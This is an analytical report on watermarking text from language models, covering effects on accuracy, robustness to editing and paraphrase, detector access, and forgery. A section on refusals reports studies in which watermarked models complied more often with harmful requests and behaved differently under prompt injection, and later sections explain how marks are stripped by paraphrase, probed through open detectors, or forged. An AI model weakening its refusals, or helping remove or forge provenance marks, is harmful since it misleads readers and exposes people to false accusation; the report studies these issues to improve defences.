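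The test makes serious faults unlikely in the deployed system, with its real keys and prompts, because loops, garbled sentences or frequent wrong answers would have annoyed users. He therefore goes too far in calling the data "absolutely worthless". His suggestion that Gemini's prose may be too weak for anyone to notice a further decline is a guess, and he partly concedes that the watermark may have nothing to do with his opinion of Gemini.

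### Side-by-side ratings and the companies' own tests

A rater who sees a marked and an unmarked answer together can notice smaller differences. Google ran such a study too, and Anthropic reports that the raters saw no difference in quality. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of comparisons. With 1,000, the margin of error would be about ±3 points, too wide to distinguish an even split from a 52% preference for the unmarked answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 51% preference, a study would need nearly 20,000 comparisons. Even then it would measure only what the raters noticed, and Gruber's complaint is that people don't read closely.

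Anthropic also says that its internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It has published no design, sample size, measure or result for these tests, so outsiders can't work out how much harm the tests could have missed. The announcement's claim that there is no "practical impact" on quality is weaker than the help page's flat statement that nothing changes. The weaker claim is easier to defend because a test can put a limit on the size of a difference but can't show that it is zero.

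OpenAI discusses output quality in its announcement of textGrain. The design gives some reason to expect little harm to quality, because each token keeps its probability on average and the key uses up only a limited part of the randomness. The outside studies of side effects described below did not include textGrain.

A study published by the European Commission (2026) concludes that methods for marking text "do not significantly lower the text quality". It covers a range of techniques, including metadata, which doesn't change the words. This conclusion is too broad to show whether a particular scheme at a particular strength lowers quality, and the results below vary greatly with both.

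### Questions with right and wrong answers

Researchers can test marked models without relying on taste by giving them questions whose answers can be checked. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, is a common choice. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026), which presents a rival scheme, reports that some watermarks lowered accuracy by 1.7% to 40.2% on LLaMA-2 and by 0.3% to 64.5% on Mistral, while SynthID-Text left it unchanged.

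A green list can do this kind of damage because the whole answer is one letter, and the bonus can lift a wrong letter above the right one. According to the same paper, a very short answer almost always comes out the same with or without the tournament. SynthID-Text's perfect result on the exam therefore shows that the scheme is safe for very short answers, but provides little evidence about long ones.

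*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) reports tests of green lists on medical exam questions with four models. At a bonus of 5, the share of responses rated as posing a risk of harm rose by 12.8 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On the three larger models, it stayed within 2 points of the unmarked rate at every bonus tested. At a bonus of 5, reasoning was less efficient and medical terms were less precise on all four models, although diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a bonus of only 0.5 to 2, so these results are better evidence about an excessive bonus than about normal use.

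Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*. They gave three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, passages from Wikipedia and asked 1,000 questions about facts stated in them, divided equally between numbers, dates, names or codes, and descriptions. For each question they compared an unmarked answer with a marked one, at a temperature of 0.7. They adjusted each scheme until its detector caught a given share of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, which makes the comparison fairer than using each scheme's default strength.

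The table shows the net loss of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. SWEET is a green-list scheme that adds no bonus where entropy is low.

| Scheme | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| Gumbel | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The losses under green lists are expected, but their size depends heavily on the task. Unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, equivalent to choosing between fewer than one and a half equally likely words on average, which leaves very little room for a signal. To reach 90% detection, the green list needed a bonus so large that perplexity rose to 12.98. One of the marked answers gives a patient's "glucrose" level. An ordinary essay has more entropy, so it would need a smaller bonus for the same detection rate.

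SWEET did slightly worse than the plain green list, although it is designed to protect words that the model predicts with high probability. Ye and colleagues found that many of the tokens that carry facts have fairly high entropy. The model can spread probability over several dates or dosages even when the passage allows only one. Any rule that uses entropy to decide where a mark is safe has this weakness.

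The figures for the Gumbel scheme and SynthID-Text are harder to explain, because a distortion-free scheme should lose nothing on average. In one example, an unmarked answer correctly cites the case "Doe v. Smith" and the SynthID-style answer cites "Doe v. Smithson". The wrong sentence is fluent, and the model assigns it a higher probability than the correct one. Gruber says ratings will not reveal this kind of error. But an unmarked model also makes such errors from time to time, so what matters is whether the watermark makes them more frequent.

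Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole loss. For TextSeal, another distortion-free scheme that Ye and colleagues tested, 7.7% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right. With 1,000 questions, the net loss of 3.9 points has a margin of error of about ±2. (The interval reported for one related scheme, 3.1 to 3.9 points, is much too narrow for 1,000 pairs.) That margin accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of key. An unlucky key could lower accuracy on many questions at once, and so could repeated contexts or some detail of how the researchers implemented the schemes. Plain Gumbel sampling has no strength setting, and Ye and colleagues don't explain what they changed to raise its detection rate from 50% to 98%.

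Ye and colleagues suggest that early marked words change the text the model has written so far, and that the model then attends less to the passage containing the facts. They measured this drop in attention, and found that errors of this kind increase as the answer gets longer. The mechanism is plausible for a green list, which leads the model into text to which it assigns low probability. It is incomplete for a distortion-free scheme, because a second unmarked run would also begin with different words. Ye and colleagues describe no comparison between two unmarked runs, which would have shown how many answers change without a watermark.

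Their remedy seems useful whatever the cause. The program finds names, numbers and dates in the supplied passage and leaves those tokens unmarked, then strengthens the model's attention to them. At 90% detection, this reduced the loss from 12.9 points to 0.9 for the green list and from 2.7 to 0.4 for the SynthID-style scheme, with almost no slowdown. A provider can use this remedy only if it has the source passage and can adjust the model's attention.

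### Refusals and tool calls

On 17 September 2026 Lasso Security, a company that sells AI security products, published *The Provenance Tax*. It ran six models on the same prompts with and without the distortion-free setting of SynthID-Text, and checked whether they still refused harmful requests and called the right software tools with the right inputs. Some tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Lasso Security found that behaviour changed in both areas, and that the effect depended on the model and the key.

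*Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the share of cases in which the two runs disagreed rose from 6.0% to 23.5% for Gemma-3-27b under prompt injection, and that compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 points. These figures are second-hand, and Blanco counts seven models while Lasso Security counts six.

A high rate of disagreement between marked and unmarked runs doesn't show that the watermark did harm, because two unmarked runs also disagree. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two unmarked runs will disagree in 18% of cases. They would disagree in 23.5% of cases if the model refused each request about 86% of the time. Lasso Security reports that on some models the watermark changed more outcomes than a change of temperature did, but a repeat of the unmarked run is the more direct comparison. A rise of 12.5 points in compliance is more serious, because random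 differences between runs should cancel out on average.

One possible cause is the use of a single key. Whether the model refuses often depends on the first few words of its answer. Chat software puts the same formatting tokens before every reply, so a scheme that uses only the last few tokens may compute the same numbers for the first word of every answer. Suppose the model starts with a refusal with probability 0.9 and otherwise complies. Under one key in ten, the Gumbel scheme would make it comply every time, and the provider uses the same key for everyone. Tournament sampling has a milder version of this effect.

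This would explain why Lasso Security's results varied with the key, and why changes in opposite directions can cancel out in totals over many prompts. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) is right to use the word "unpredictable", because distortion-free sampling doesn't make compliance more likely in general, but a particular key might. If the openings are the cause, a provider can leave the first words of each answer unmarked without weakening detection much, or use many keys so that refusals don't all depend on the same one.

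### What a provider could measure

These studies suggest a better test than any the companies have published in detail. A provider would run each prompt three times, twice without the watermark and once with it. The two unmarked runs would show how much answers vary anyway, so only a larger difference between marked and unmarked answers would count against the watermark. Repeating the marked run with several keys would show whether the key in use is unusually bad. The prompts should include long factual answers and requests the model should refuse, because a wrong date or a failed refusal matters more than the choice between "grey" and "overcast".

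If marking changes about 11.5% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as it did for TextSeal in Ye and colleagues' experiment, a provider needs to test about 9,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of one percentage point. For the same chance of detecting a loss of a tenth of a point, it needs about 900,000. A test of that size is expensive for a university group, but much smaller than the 20 million responses that Google has already analysed.

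## Measuring what survives editing, paraphrase and translation

Detection rates usually refer to text exactly as the model wrote it, but people correct, shorten, reword and translate such text before anyone tests it. Pasting the text elsewhere or retyping it without mistakes doesn't change the score, because the watermark is in the words and the detector receives the same tokens. Other changes remove some of the signal, and the amount depends mainly on where they fall and on how many earlier tokens the scheme uses as context.

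### What one changed word does

Suppose a scheme uses a context of four tokens, and an editor replaces "overcast" with "grey" in the sentence "The weather today was cold and overcast, with a light wind." The detector looks up the keyed number for "grey", which played no part in the model's choice. The next four tokens (the comma, "with", "a" and "light") haven't changed, but the program used "overcast" to compute their numbers, and the detector gets different numbers because it uses "grey". "Wind" is the first token that counts again, because the four tokens before it don't include the edited word.

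Replacing one token therefore spoils five positions, the token itself and the four after it. Inserting a token spoils the next four and adds one unmarked token, while deleting a token spoils only the next four. Moving a whole paragraph spoils at most four tokens at each of the three new joins in the text.

Once an edit destroys a token's watermark signal, the token scores like one in unmarked text and gives no evidence either way. As edits add up, the text's overall score drifts toward the level expected by chance.

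### Scattered edits and edits in one block

A position keeps its signal only if the token and its whole context are unchanged. If each token is edited independently with probability *e*, and the context is *m* tokens long, the share of positions that keep their signal is (1 − *e*)^(*m* + 1). With four tokens of context, editing 10% of the tokens leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of positions intact, and editing 25% leaves 0.75⁵, or 24%.

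| Context | 10% of tokens edited | 25% edited | 50% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed list) | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 token | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 tokens | 73% | 42% | 13% |
| 4 tokens | 59% | 24% | 3% |
| 8 tokens | 39% | 8% | 0.2% |

Rewriting one paragraph damages the watermark much less than changing a word or two in every sentence, because the contexts spoiled by neighboring edits overlap. In a 200-token text with a four-token context, rewriting a block of 20 tokens spoils 24 positions and leaves 88% of positions intact. Rewriting a block of 50 leaves 73%.

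Real editing usually falls between these cases. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* simulates edits to scattered single tokens and to stretches that average eight tokens. With a four-token context, changing 10% of a text in stretches of eight would spoil about 15% of the positions. Individual documents vary around these averages. In the same experiments, edits designed to leave at least 30% of positions intact left less than that in 4% to 33% of documents, depending on the model, the scheme and the pattern of edits.

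Adding unmarked text leaves the marked tokens intact and only adds noise. If a person puts 400 marked tokens into a 4,000-token document, a test of the whole document gives a result about 3.2 times weaker than a test of the marked tokens alone, since the noise grows with the square root of the length. The window search described earlier can recover most of that loss.

### What the loss means for a detector

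The expected score above chance is proportional to the share of positions left intact, and the length of text needed for the same average result grows with the inverse square of that share. A checker needs about 2.9 times as much text if 59% of the positions are intact, and about 18 times as much if 24% are.

One of Aaronson's readers asked whether a watermark would catch a student who hands in a model's essay after changing a small percentage of it. That depends on how many of the tokens were open, meaning that the model had more than one plausible choice. The next table gives rough detection rates for an 800-word essay (about 1,070 tokens) with scattered edits, watermarked under the Gumbel scheme with a four-token context. The estimates assume a 1% false positive rate, a bell-curve approximation, and an even choice between two words at each open token.

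| Tokens edited | Detected if 1 token in 5 is open | Detected if half are open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | over 99% |
| 5% | 58% | over 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 99% |
| 25% | 6% | 35% |

The watermark in an essay on an open-ended subject would survive a normal round of corrections, but the watermark in a factual essay might not. A university that treated a negative result as proof of honest work would make mistakes with both kinds of essay, though much more often with factual ones.

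### Short contexts against long ones

The results in the first table strongly favor a short context, or none at all, as in the fixed list of Zhao and colleagues. But as explained earlier, shortening the context makes the pattern easier for outsiders to learn and makes contexts recur more often.

Most of the designs described so far use a context of two to four tokens. In the table, increasing the context from two tokens to four nearly halves the share of positions left intact at 25% scattered edits.

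A watermark that survives editing also gives forgers one way to alter a text and keep the mark. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning while disrupting the watermark in only four existing tokens, so a long text would still test as watermarked.

### How textGrain performs

OpenAI has published more about the weaknesses of its text watermark than its competitors have about theirs. Rijo gives the figures, all for a target false positive rate of 1%:

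- The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, a length of roughly 150 words.
- It found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages on the same subject.
- Rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.
- Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words changed.

Rijo adds that the pattern mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

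The signal shrinks proportionally less than the detection rate, which drops from 80% to 17%. On the bell curve, a rate of 80% means that the average marked passage scores about 3.2 standard deviations above chance, and a rate of 17% means about 1.4. If both figures refer to 200-token passages, about 43% of the signal survived the edits. Because the threshold is at 2.3, that loss moves most passages from just above it to just below it. A passage several times as long would start much further above the threshold and could lose more of its signal before falling below it.

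The scattered-edit formula gives 42% for a context of two tokens and 24% for a context of four, so the published rate is in the range one would expect from the formula. The rate isn't good evidence of the context length OpenAI uses, because OpenAI counted changed words while the formula uses tokens, and a word can consist of several tokens. A longer context would also fit the same result if the edits came in clusters.

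For unedited psychology passages, the reported detection rate rises from 80% at 200 tokens to 95% at 400. If all the passages were equally easy to mark, the rate at 400 tokens would be about 98%. It is probably lower because some passages have little entropy and stay hard to detect even at twice the length.

A detection rate also depends on the model and its settings. Sander and colleagues detected textGrain in 89% of unedited 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. Their answers therefore carried a clearly stronger signal than OpenAI's, equivalent to having nearly twice as much text. They used an open model at a temperature of 1, asked questions that invite loose explanation, and set the strength of the watermark so that the text was as varied as under other schemes. Any of these choices could explain the difference.

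OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but according to Rijo, the company gives no figures for that comparison. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether changing a quarter of the words would weaken the other watermarks less than it weakens textGrain.

### Whether textGrain is unusually fragile

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, in some cases, a test can find the Gumbel mark in a heavily edited text but no test can find textGrain's. How much weight this result deserves depends on the exact conditions.

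In this analysis, the share of tokens that still carry the watermark falls as *n*^(−*p*), where *n* is the number of tokens, and the probability that the model picks a token other than its most likely one falls as *n*^(−*q*). As *n* grows, a detector can find the textGrain watermark if *p* + *q* is below ½, and the Gumbel watermark if 2*p* + *q* is below 1.

Suppose first that the model's uncertainty doesn't depend on the text's length, so *q* is 0. Both conditions then reduce to *p* < ½, so edits alone don't distinguish the two schemes. Each only requires the number of surviving tokens to grow faster than the square root of the length.

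The schemes differ when the model is also nearly certain of each word. With 10,000 tokens and a *q* of ¼, the model departs from its most likely token about 10% of the time. Detection then requires roughly 10% of the tokens to survive with textGrain and roughly 3% with the Gumbel scheme. The theory leaves out constant factors, so these percentages illustrate the ratio between the schemes but don't predict real detection rates.

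Even this advantage requires a better test than the simple sum of scores that most detectors use. With the simple sum, the condition for the Gumbel mark is also *p* + *q* < ½. A provider that switched from textGrain to the Gumbel scheme but kept the simple sum would gain none of the extra range in the theorem, although it might gain from the stronger signal in each token.

### Earlier tests of edits and paraphrase

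The early academic results were much more encouraging than OpenAI's. In 2023 Kuditipudi and colleagues corrupted 40% to 50% of the tokens in watermarked text with random substitutions, insertions and deletions, and still reliably detected the mark (p ≤ 0.01) in passages of only 35 tokens. Under a scheme with four tokens of context, that much editing would leave between 3% and 8% of the positions intact.

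Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark uses a secret list of random numbers. Because the numbers don't depend on the preceding tokens, a changed word damages the watermark only at its own position. Insertions and deletions would still put the rest of the text out of step with the list, so the detector searches for the alignment between the two that needs the fewest corrections, skipping entries in either where necessary.

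That search takes a lot of computation, which grows with the length of the text, the length of the list and the square of the length of the block that the detector aligns. The detector then repeats the search with many random lists to find out what score chance alone would give, and a p-value of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 repeats. A company that checks millions of texts against a very long list could hardly do this much computation.

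The 35-token result is also partly due to the choice of models. OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B continue a text freely, so their output has plenty of entropy. With Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions, Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect the watermark in only about 25% of responses, which had a median length of about 100 tokens, even before any editing. The watermark in those responses was also less robust to some of the automatic paraphrases they tried. Current chatbots are closer to Alpaca in this respect, so the weaker result is more relevant to them.

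Kirchenbauer and colleagues studied more natural changes in the same year. People rewrote marked passages, unwatermarked language models paraphrased them, and the researchers mixed marked text into longer documents written by people. According to *Reliability of Watermarks for LLMs*, a page on this study, the main result was that after strong human paraphrasing, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens, or about 600 words, to identify the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

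A watermark can survive a rewrite because rewriters are less thorough than they think. They keep names, set phrases and sometimes whole clauses, and the contexts within these fragments stay intact. The fragments are a small part of any one paragraph, but they add up over several pages. The independent-edits formula is a poor guide to paraphrase because the changes come in clumps, with untouched phrases in between.

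For paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and by models built for the purpose, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an area under the curve above 0.85 at 200 tokens. This is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If scores follow a bell curve, an area of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 19% at a false positive rate of 1%, which is close to OpenAI's 17%. The early optimism and the recent disappointment are partly due to papers reporting different statistics.

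### SynthID-Text under paraphrase and translation

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested the scheme on which Claude's watermark is based and found that detection accuracy dropped sharply even under light paraphrasing or translation. The paper presents a rival design, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses, but other work supports its findings. According to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, published tests show that marks of this kind largely survive light edits but become much harder to detect after paraphrase or translation. Google's own paper on SynthID-Text acknowledges the second point.

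Light editing leaves far more of the watermark signal than light paraphrasing does. An editor who corrects a few errors leaves long runs of tokens unchanged. Slightly rephrasing each sentence changes a word or two in every run, and in a scheme with four tokens of context, a change every five tokens is enough to spoil the signal at nearly all positions.

Translation changes the text more than paraphrase does, leaving almost none of the original tokens except names and numbers. If Claude translates a Gemini text into French, the French carries Claude's mark and hardly any of Gemini's. Translating a text back into its first language restores some of the original phrases by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect their mark from 50 tokens after translating the text into French or Russian and back, though again they used models that write freely and the alignment search.

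In line with these findings, Anthropic says that Claude's watermark survives light editing and that a complete rewrite removes it. Nemecek and colleagues consider this consistent with results on open models, but note that nobody outside Anthropic can test it on Claude because the company hasn't disclosed its settings or thresholds. They recommend testing the deployed detector on a standard set of edits and paraphrases. The detector would have to return a score, because a yes-or-no answer would hide most of what the test could measure. For example, a text whose score fell from 9 standard deviations to 5 would get a "yes" both times.

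### Watermarks tied to meaning

A paraphrase changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning, so several research groups have tried to put the watermark in the meaning. SemStamp (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which *SemField* (2026) cites as a predecessor, marks whole sentences. It uses an embedding model, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be thought of as a point on a map.

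The scheme divides the map into regions. The key and the region of the previous sentence determine which regions are allowed for the next one. The language model drafts sentences until one lands in an allowed region, and the program keeps that one. To test a text, the checker places each sentence on the map and counts how many are in allowed regions. The scheme resembles Meiburg's choice between two drafts, but it uses the sentence's meaning instead of whether its length is odd or even.

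An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Say a quarter of the regions are allowed at each step. In an unmarked text of 20 sentences, an average of 5 would land in allowed regions by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.9. In a marked text all 20 do, which is 7.7 standard deviations above chance. Now suppose someone rewords every sentence, which might remove almost all of a token-level mark, and 80% of the sentences stay in the same region. A sentence is certain to count only if both it and the one before it stay in their regions, which is true of 64%. The rest land in an allowed region a quarter of the time, so the average count is 14.6, still 5 standard deviations above chance.

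With these numbers, the model has to write four drafts on average for every sentence it keeps. If only one sentence correctly answers the question, it has a three in four chance of falling outside the allowed regions, and the program must then either leave it unmarked or print something worse. Short texts are also harder to identify, because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. An unmarked text of five sentences has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing in allowed regions every time, so no five-sentence answer can give stronger evidence than that. A paraphrase that merges or splits sentences changes the count, and a translation keeps the mark only if the embedding model represents both languages in the same space.

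*PostMark* (2024) adds the mark after the text is finished. An embedding model picks a set of words that suit the text's meaning, and a second step works them in. A paraphrase on the same subject tends to lead to a similar set of words and to keep many of them, so detection stays relatively high. Because the method doesn't need the model's probabilities, a company could mark text from somebody else's model. But it changes finished text to add the signal, which people wrongly accuse Claude's watermark of doing.

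A third option is to combine token-level and meaning-level signals. SynGuard, proposed in the SynthID study, keeps SynthID-Text's keyed choice between tokens and adds a component that steers the model toward wording favoured for its meaning. The combination is meant to leave one signal in place when an edit destroys the other.

It is still unclear how much these methods help in practice. Aaronson says that watermarks at the level of meaning seem to work and should be much harder to remove, but that they have no theoretical guarantees. Meta's *TextSeal* leaves them out of its comparisons because they need an additional model to compute the meaning, which makes them harder to deploy. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described for their own products all work on tokens.

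### A limit on every scheme

Deliberate removal of today's token-level marks is feasible with a little extra work, which Aaronson regards as their central technical drawback. A theorem suggests that better designs can raise the cost of removal but can't rule it out. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Barak and colleagues considered "strong" watermarks, which nobody with realistic computing power can erase without clearly lowering the quality of the text. They proved that no such watermark exists if two assumptions hold:

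1. The person who wants to erase the mark can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt.
2. Small changes that preserve quality connect the good answers to one another well enough that a person can get from the marked answer to a practically random good one in a reasonable number of steps.

Neither assumption requires the key, or even knowledge of which scheme the provider uses. A detector must have a low false alarm rate, so it rarely flags unmarked text. It can't distinguish such text from a good answer chosen without regard to the key, so it will rarely flag that answer either. This argument doesn't depend on how the mark works, so it covers marks tied to meaning as well as marks in tokens.

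Zhang, Barak and colleagues argue that the assumptions become more plausible as models improve, because judging an answer is generally easier than writing one. Aaronson also calls them plausible and concludes that no method will be completely foolproof.

Others doubt that the assumptions hold for real text. In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both and found that passages still showed traces of their origin after hundreds of changes, and that automatic judges of quality often made mistakes. The second assumption is also questionable for tasks with few good answers. In a sonnet on a set theme, for example, a small change usually breaks the rhyme or metre, so it may be impossible to get from one good version to another by small changes without passing through bad ones. But a task with very few good answers also leaves little room for a watermark.

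These doubts are about how hard a watermark is to remove in practice, and they do not affect the proof. They still matter because a watermark can be useful without being strong in the theorem's sense. Kuditipudi and colleagues set a more modest goal, that escaping detection should take about as much effort as producing the text without the marked model. A watermark largely meets that goal if removing it requires rewriting every sentence, but falls well short if the detector finds it in only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words change.

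The theorem is also compatible with the robustness proofs of Zhao and colleagues and of Mazor and colleagues, which cover only a limited number of edits. Zhang, Barak and colleagues allow any number of changes as long as the loss of quality is limited.

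## Deciding who can check, and preventing forgery

For most watermarks, the detector uses the same secret key as the program that marks the text. The textGrain detector, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, uses the key to rebuild the whole table of scores at every position. Anyone who can rebuild this table could also use it to choose high-scoring words and write a text that tests positive. A provider that published its key would therefore let everyone add the mark as well as check for it.

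In *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe how an attacker with the key could put the mark on masses of text that no AI wrote, until nobody trusted a positive result. The mark would also become useless as proof that a text came from a particular source. A provider with this kind of watermark therefore has good reason to keep the key to itself, and then has to decide who may submit texts for testing.

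### Open, limited or no access

An open detector would let teachers check essays and editors check submissions without the provider's permission. Researchers could measure error rates on real output instead of relying on the provider's figures.

But an open detector also helps people who want to defeat the mark. They can change a few words, test again, and stop when the result turns negative. Repeated tests can also show which words the key favours, which helps forgers. A score reveals more than a yes-or-no answer, because it shows whether each small change helped. Researchers need the score too, so hiding it makes independent evaluation harder.

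Another worry is how people will use the results. Rijo reports that OpenAI is keeping its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Many users would also test in ways that produce more false alarms, such as checking each paragraph of an essay separately.

Limited access reduces both problems, since the provider knows who is testing and can cut off anyone who probes the detector. But it also lets the provider choose who examines its system, and it excludes many people who have a practical reason to check a text.

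Fairoze and colleagues raise three objections to any detector the provider runs. The person checking has to hand over the text, which may be confidential. The service costs money to run. And if a court wants to know whether a company's model produced a harmful text, the accused company shouldn't run the test. An independent body could hold the key instead, but it could then also forge the mark.

A provider could also keep its detector private and use the watermark only for its own purposes, such as keeping its model's output out of future training data. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give this example and note that a few false positives would be acceptable there. Attackers cannot probe a private detector, and it exposes nobody to a false accusation, but teachers and editors cannot use it. It is also not an option for Anthropic,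 which says EU law requires it to give certain organisations access.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offer

As of December 2026, none of the three companies advertises a public tool for testing text, though all of them have one for other media.

| Company | Who can test text | What anyone can test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations and some business customers, on request | Files with signed C2PA metadata |
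| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations, on application | Images and audio |
| Google | No public access; selected testers from 2025 | Images, video and audio |

Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview. The eligible groups it lists are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output for legal reasons. A school can ask for access, but the list doesn't mention individual teachers. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

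OpenAI began taking applications on 5 October 2026 and decides them case by case. According to Rijo, its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced the company's public checking tool, which started with images in May and added audio in July.

Accounts of Google's text detector conflict, partly because Google has released two different things. In 2024 it published the code for SynthID-Text, which Digital Trends covered under the headline *Google’s AI detection tool is now available for anyone to try*. The story quotes Google as saying the code would help developers and businesses "identify their AI-generated content". Developers who use the code choose their own keys, so they can't use it to test for Gemini's mark. The same will be true of textGrain if OpenAI releases the code,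 as it plans to, but keeps its key private.

The second release was a website for checking content from Google's own tools, which Google's *SynthID Detector* announced in 2025. It accepted text, but only early testers could use it, and journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's product page, *SynthID*, still listed a "text snippet" among the things users could upload. By October 2026, the updated page, *Google SynthID*, announced that the detector was opening to everyone but listed only images, video and audio.

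Google's pages describe a text detector for selected testers, and later a public detector with no mention of text. They don't indicate that the public could ever test text for Gemini's watermark, and it is unclear whether the early testers still can. A guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) describes the website as open only to early testers and journalists, which no longer matches Google's page.

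### A mark that anyone can check

Gruber argues that a useful watermark would be one anyone can check, and he finds it unacceptable that Claude's and Gemini's marks depend on secrets held by the companies. The French government warns that proprietary tools from mostly non-European developers would create critical dependencies in justice, elections and journalism, according to *GenAI developers see France push for common EU labelling requirements* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France supports a "universal detector", partly so that websites hosting content don't need a separate agreement with every AI company.

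Gruber says no single detector for all language models can exist, and he is right that no program can recognise every model's text, since some models have no watermark. However, one website could pass a text to each provider's detector and combine the answers. That would be more convenient, but everyone would still depend on the companies' secret keys.

Cryptography offers a way to remove that dependence. A digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a public key, which can't be used to sign. Fairoze and colleagues hide such a signature in the model's text:

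1. The model writes a block of about ten tokens in the usual way.
2. The program hashes this block and signs the result with the private key. The signature is a string of 768 bits that looks random.
3. For each bit, the model drafts another block of the same length. The program hashes the draft to a single bit, 0 or 1, and asks for a new draft if the bit is wrong.
4. A checker hashes the first block, reads one bit from each later block, and uses the public key to test whether the bits form a valid signature.

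The signature bits look random, so the program in effect decides by coin flip which drafts to keep, much as in Meiburg's argument. This preserves the model's probabilities as long as each block leaves the model enough choice. Unmarked text has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature. People can check a confidential text on their own computers.

With these settings, the scheme needs 7,690 tokens, or about 5,800 words, for one complete signature. The model also has to write two drafts of each signature block on average. If there is only one sensible way to write a block, the program may never find a draft with the right bit. Longer blocks make that less likely but require even more text.

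The basic version is also fragile. Changing one token gives that block's bit an even chance of flipping, and a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid. If one token were changed in each of ten blocks, the signature would still be valid only about one time in 1,000. Lin and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier signature-based watermarks. Public checking also lets anyone trying to remove the mark test their attempts in private as often as they like.

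This kind of mark could suit a long official report that people republish unchanged. It would not work for a student's 800-word essay with the settings above, because the essay is too short to hold a signature.

### Why forgery may matter more than removal

Forging a watermark means making a text test positive when the model didn't write it. A forger may not need the key, because marked text contains clues to the words the key favours. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* cites four studies that demonstrated such attacks on green-list schemes.

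A short context makes a mark easier to learn, and therefore to forge. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) proposes a scheme to reduce this risk without making the mark easier to remove. In this scheme, several tokens of the context can each support detection independently. It is hard to judge how well Claude's watermark resists forgery, since it isn't a green-list scheme and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its settings.

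Removing a watermark leaves text like any other unmarked text, and a negative result does not prove that a human wrote it. A forged watermark creates false evidence, which could lead a university to punish an honest student or make a company appear responsible for harmful text that its model never produced. The possibility of forgery also lets people whose text carries a real watermark claim that somebody forged the mark.

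Removing a watermark will probably be far more common than forging one, since anyone passing off a model's work as their own has a reason to try it, while few people want to frame somebody else. Forgery is the greater danger where a positive result can lead to a penalty. The European Commission's study includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark in its definition of reliability.

A detector's false positive rate gives no protection against forgery, because it applies only to text written independently of the key. A forger's text depends on the key through the marked examples or detector results the forger has seen. Lin and colleagues point out that honest people's text can depend on the key too. Someone may rewrite a model's answer so thoroughly that little of the original is left, but the new text could still be correlated with the key. As marked text spreads, even writing done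 entirely by people may pick up some of its patterns.

### Unforgeability and recoverability

Lin and colleagues define a stronger guarantee, which they call unforgeability. They assume an attacker can collect marked answers to any prompts and use the detector freely. With public checking, the attacker also has the checking key. The watermark is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power can produce a text that tests positive but isn't close to any of the collected answers. "Close" means roughly that the text is an approximate copy of part of an answer.

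Changing one character of a signed message makes an ordinary digital signature invalid, so a watermark that worked the same way wouldn't survive any editing. Lin and colleagues therefore designed "robust" signatures, which remain valid for messages close to the signed one but not for distant ones. They built these from ordinary signatures and a special hash function, whose short outputs can still be used to tell whether two messages are close.

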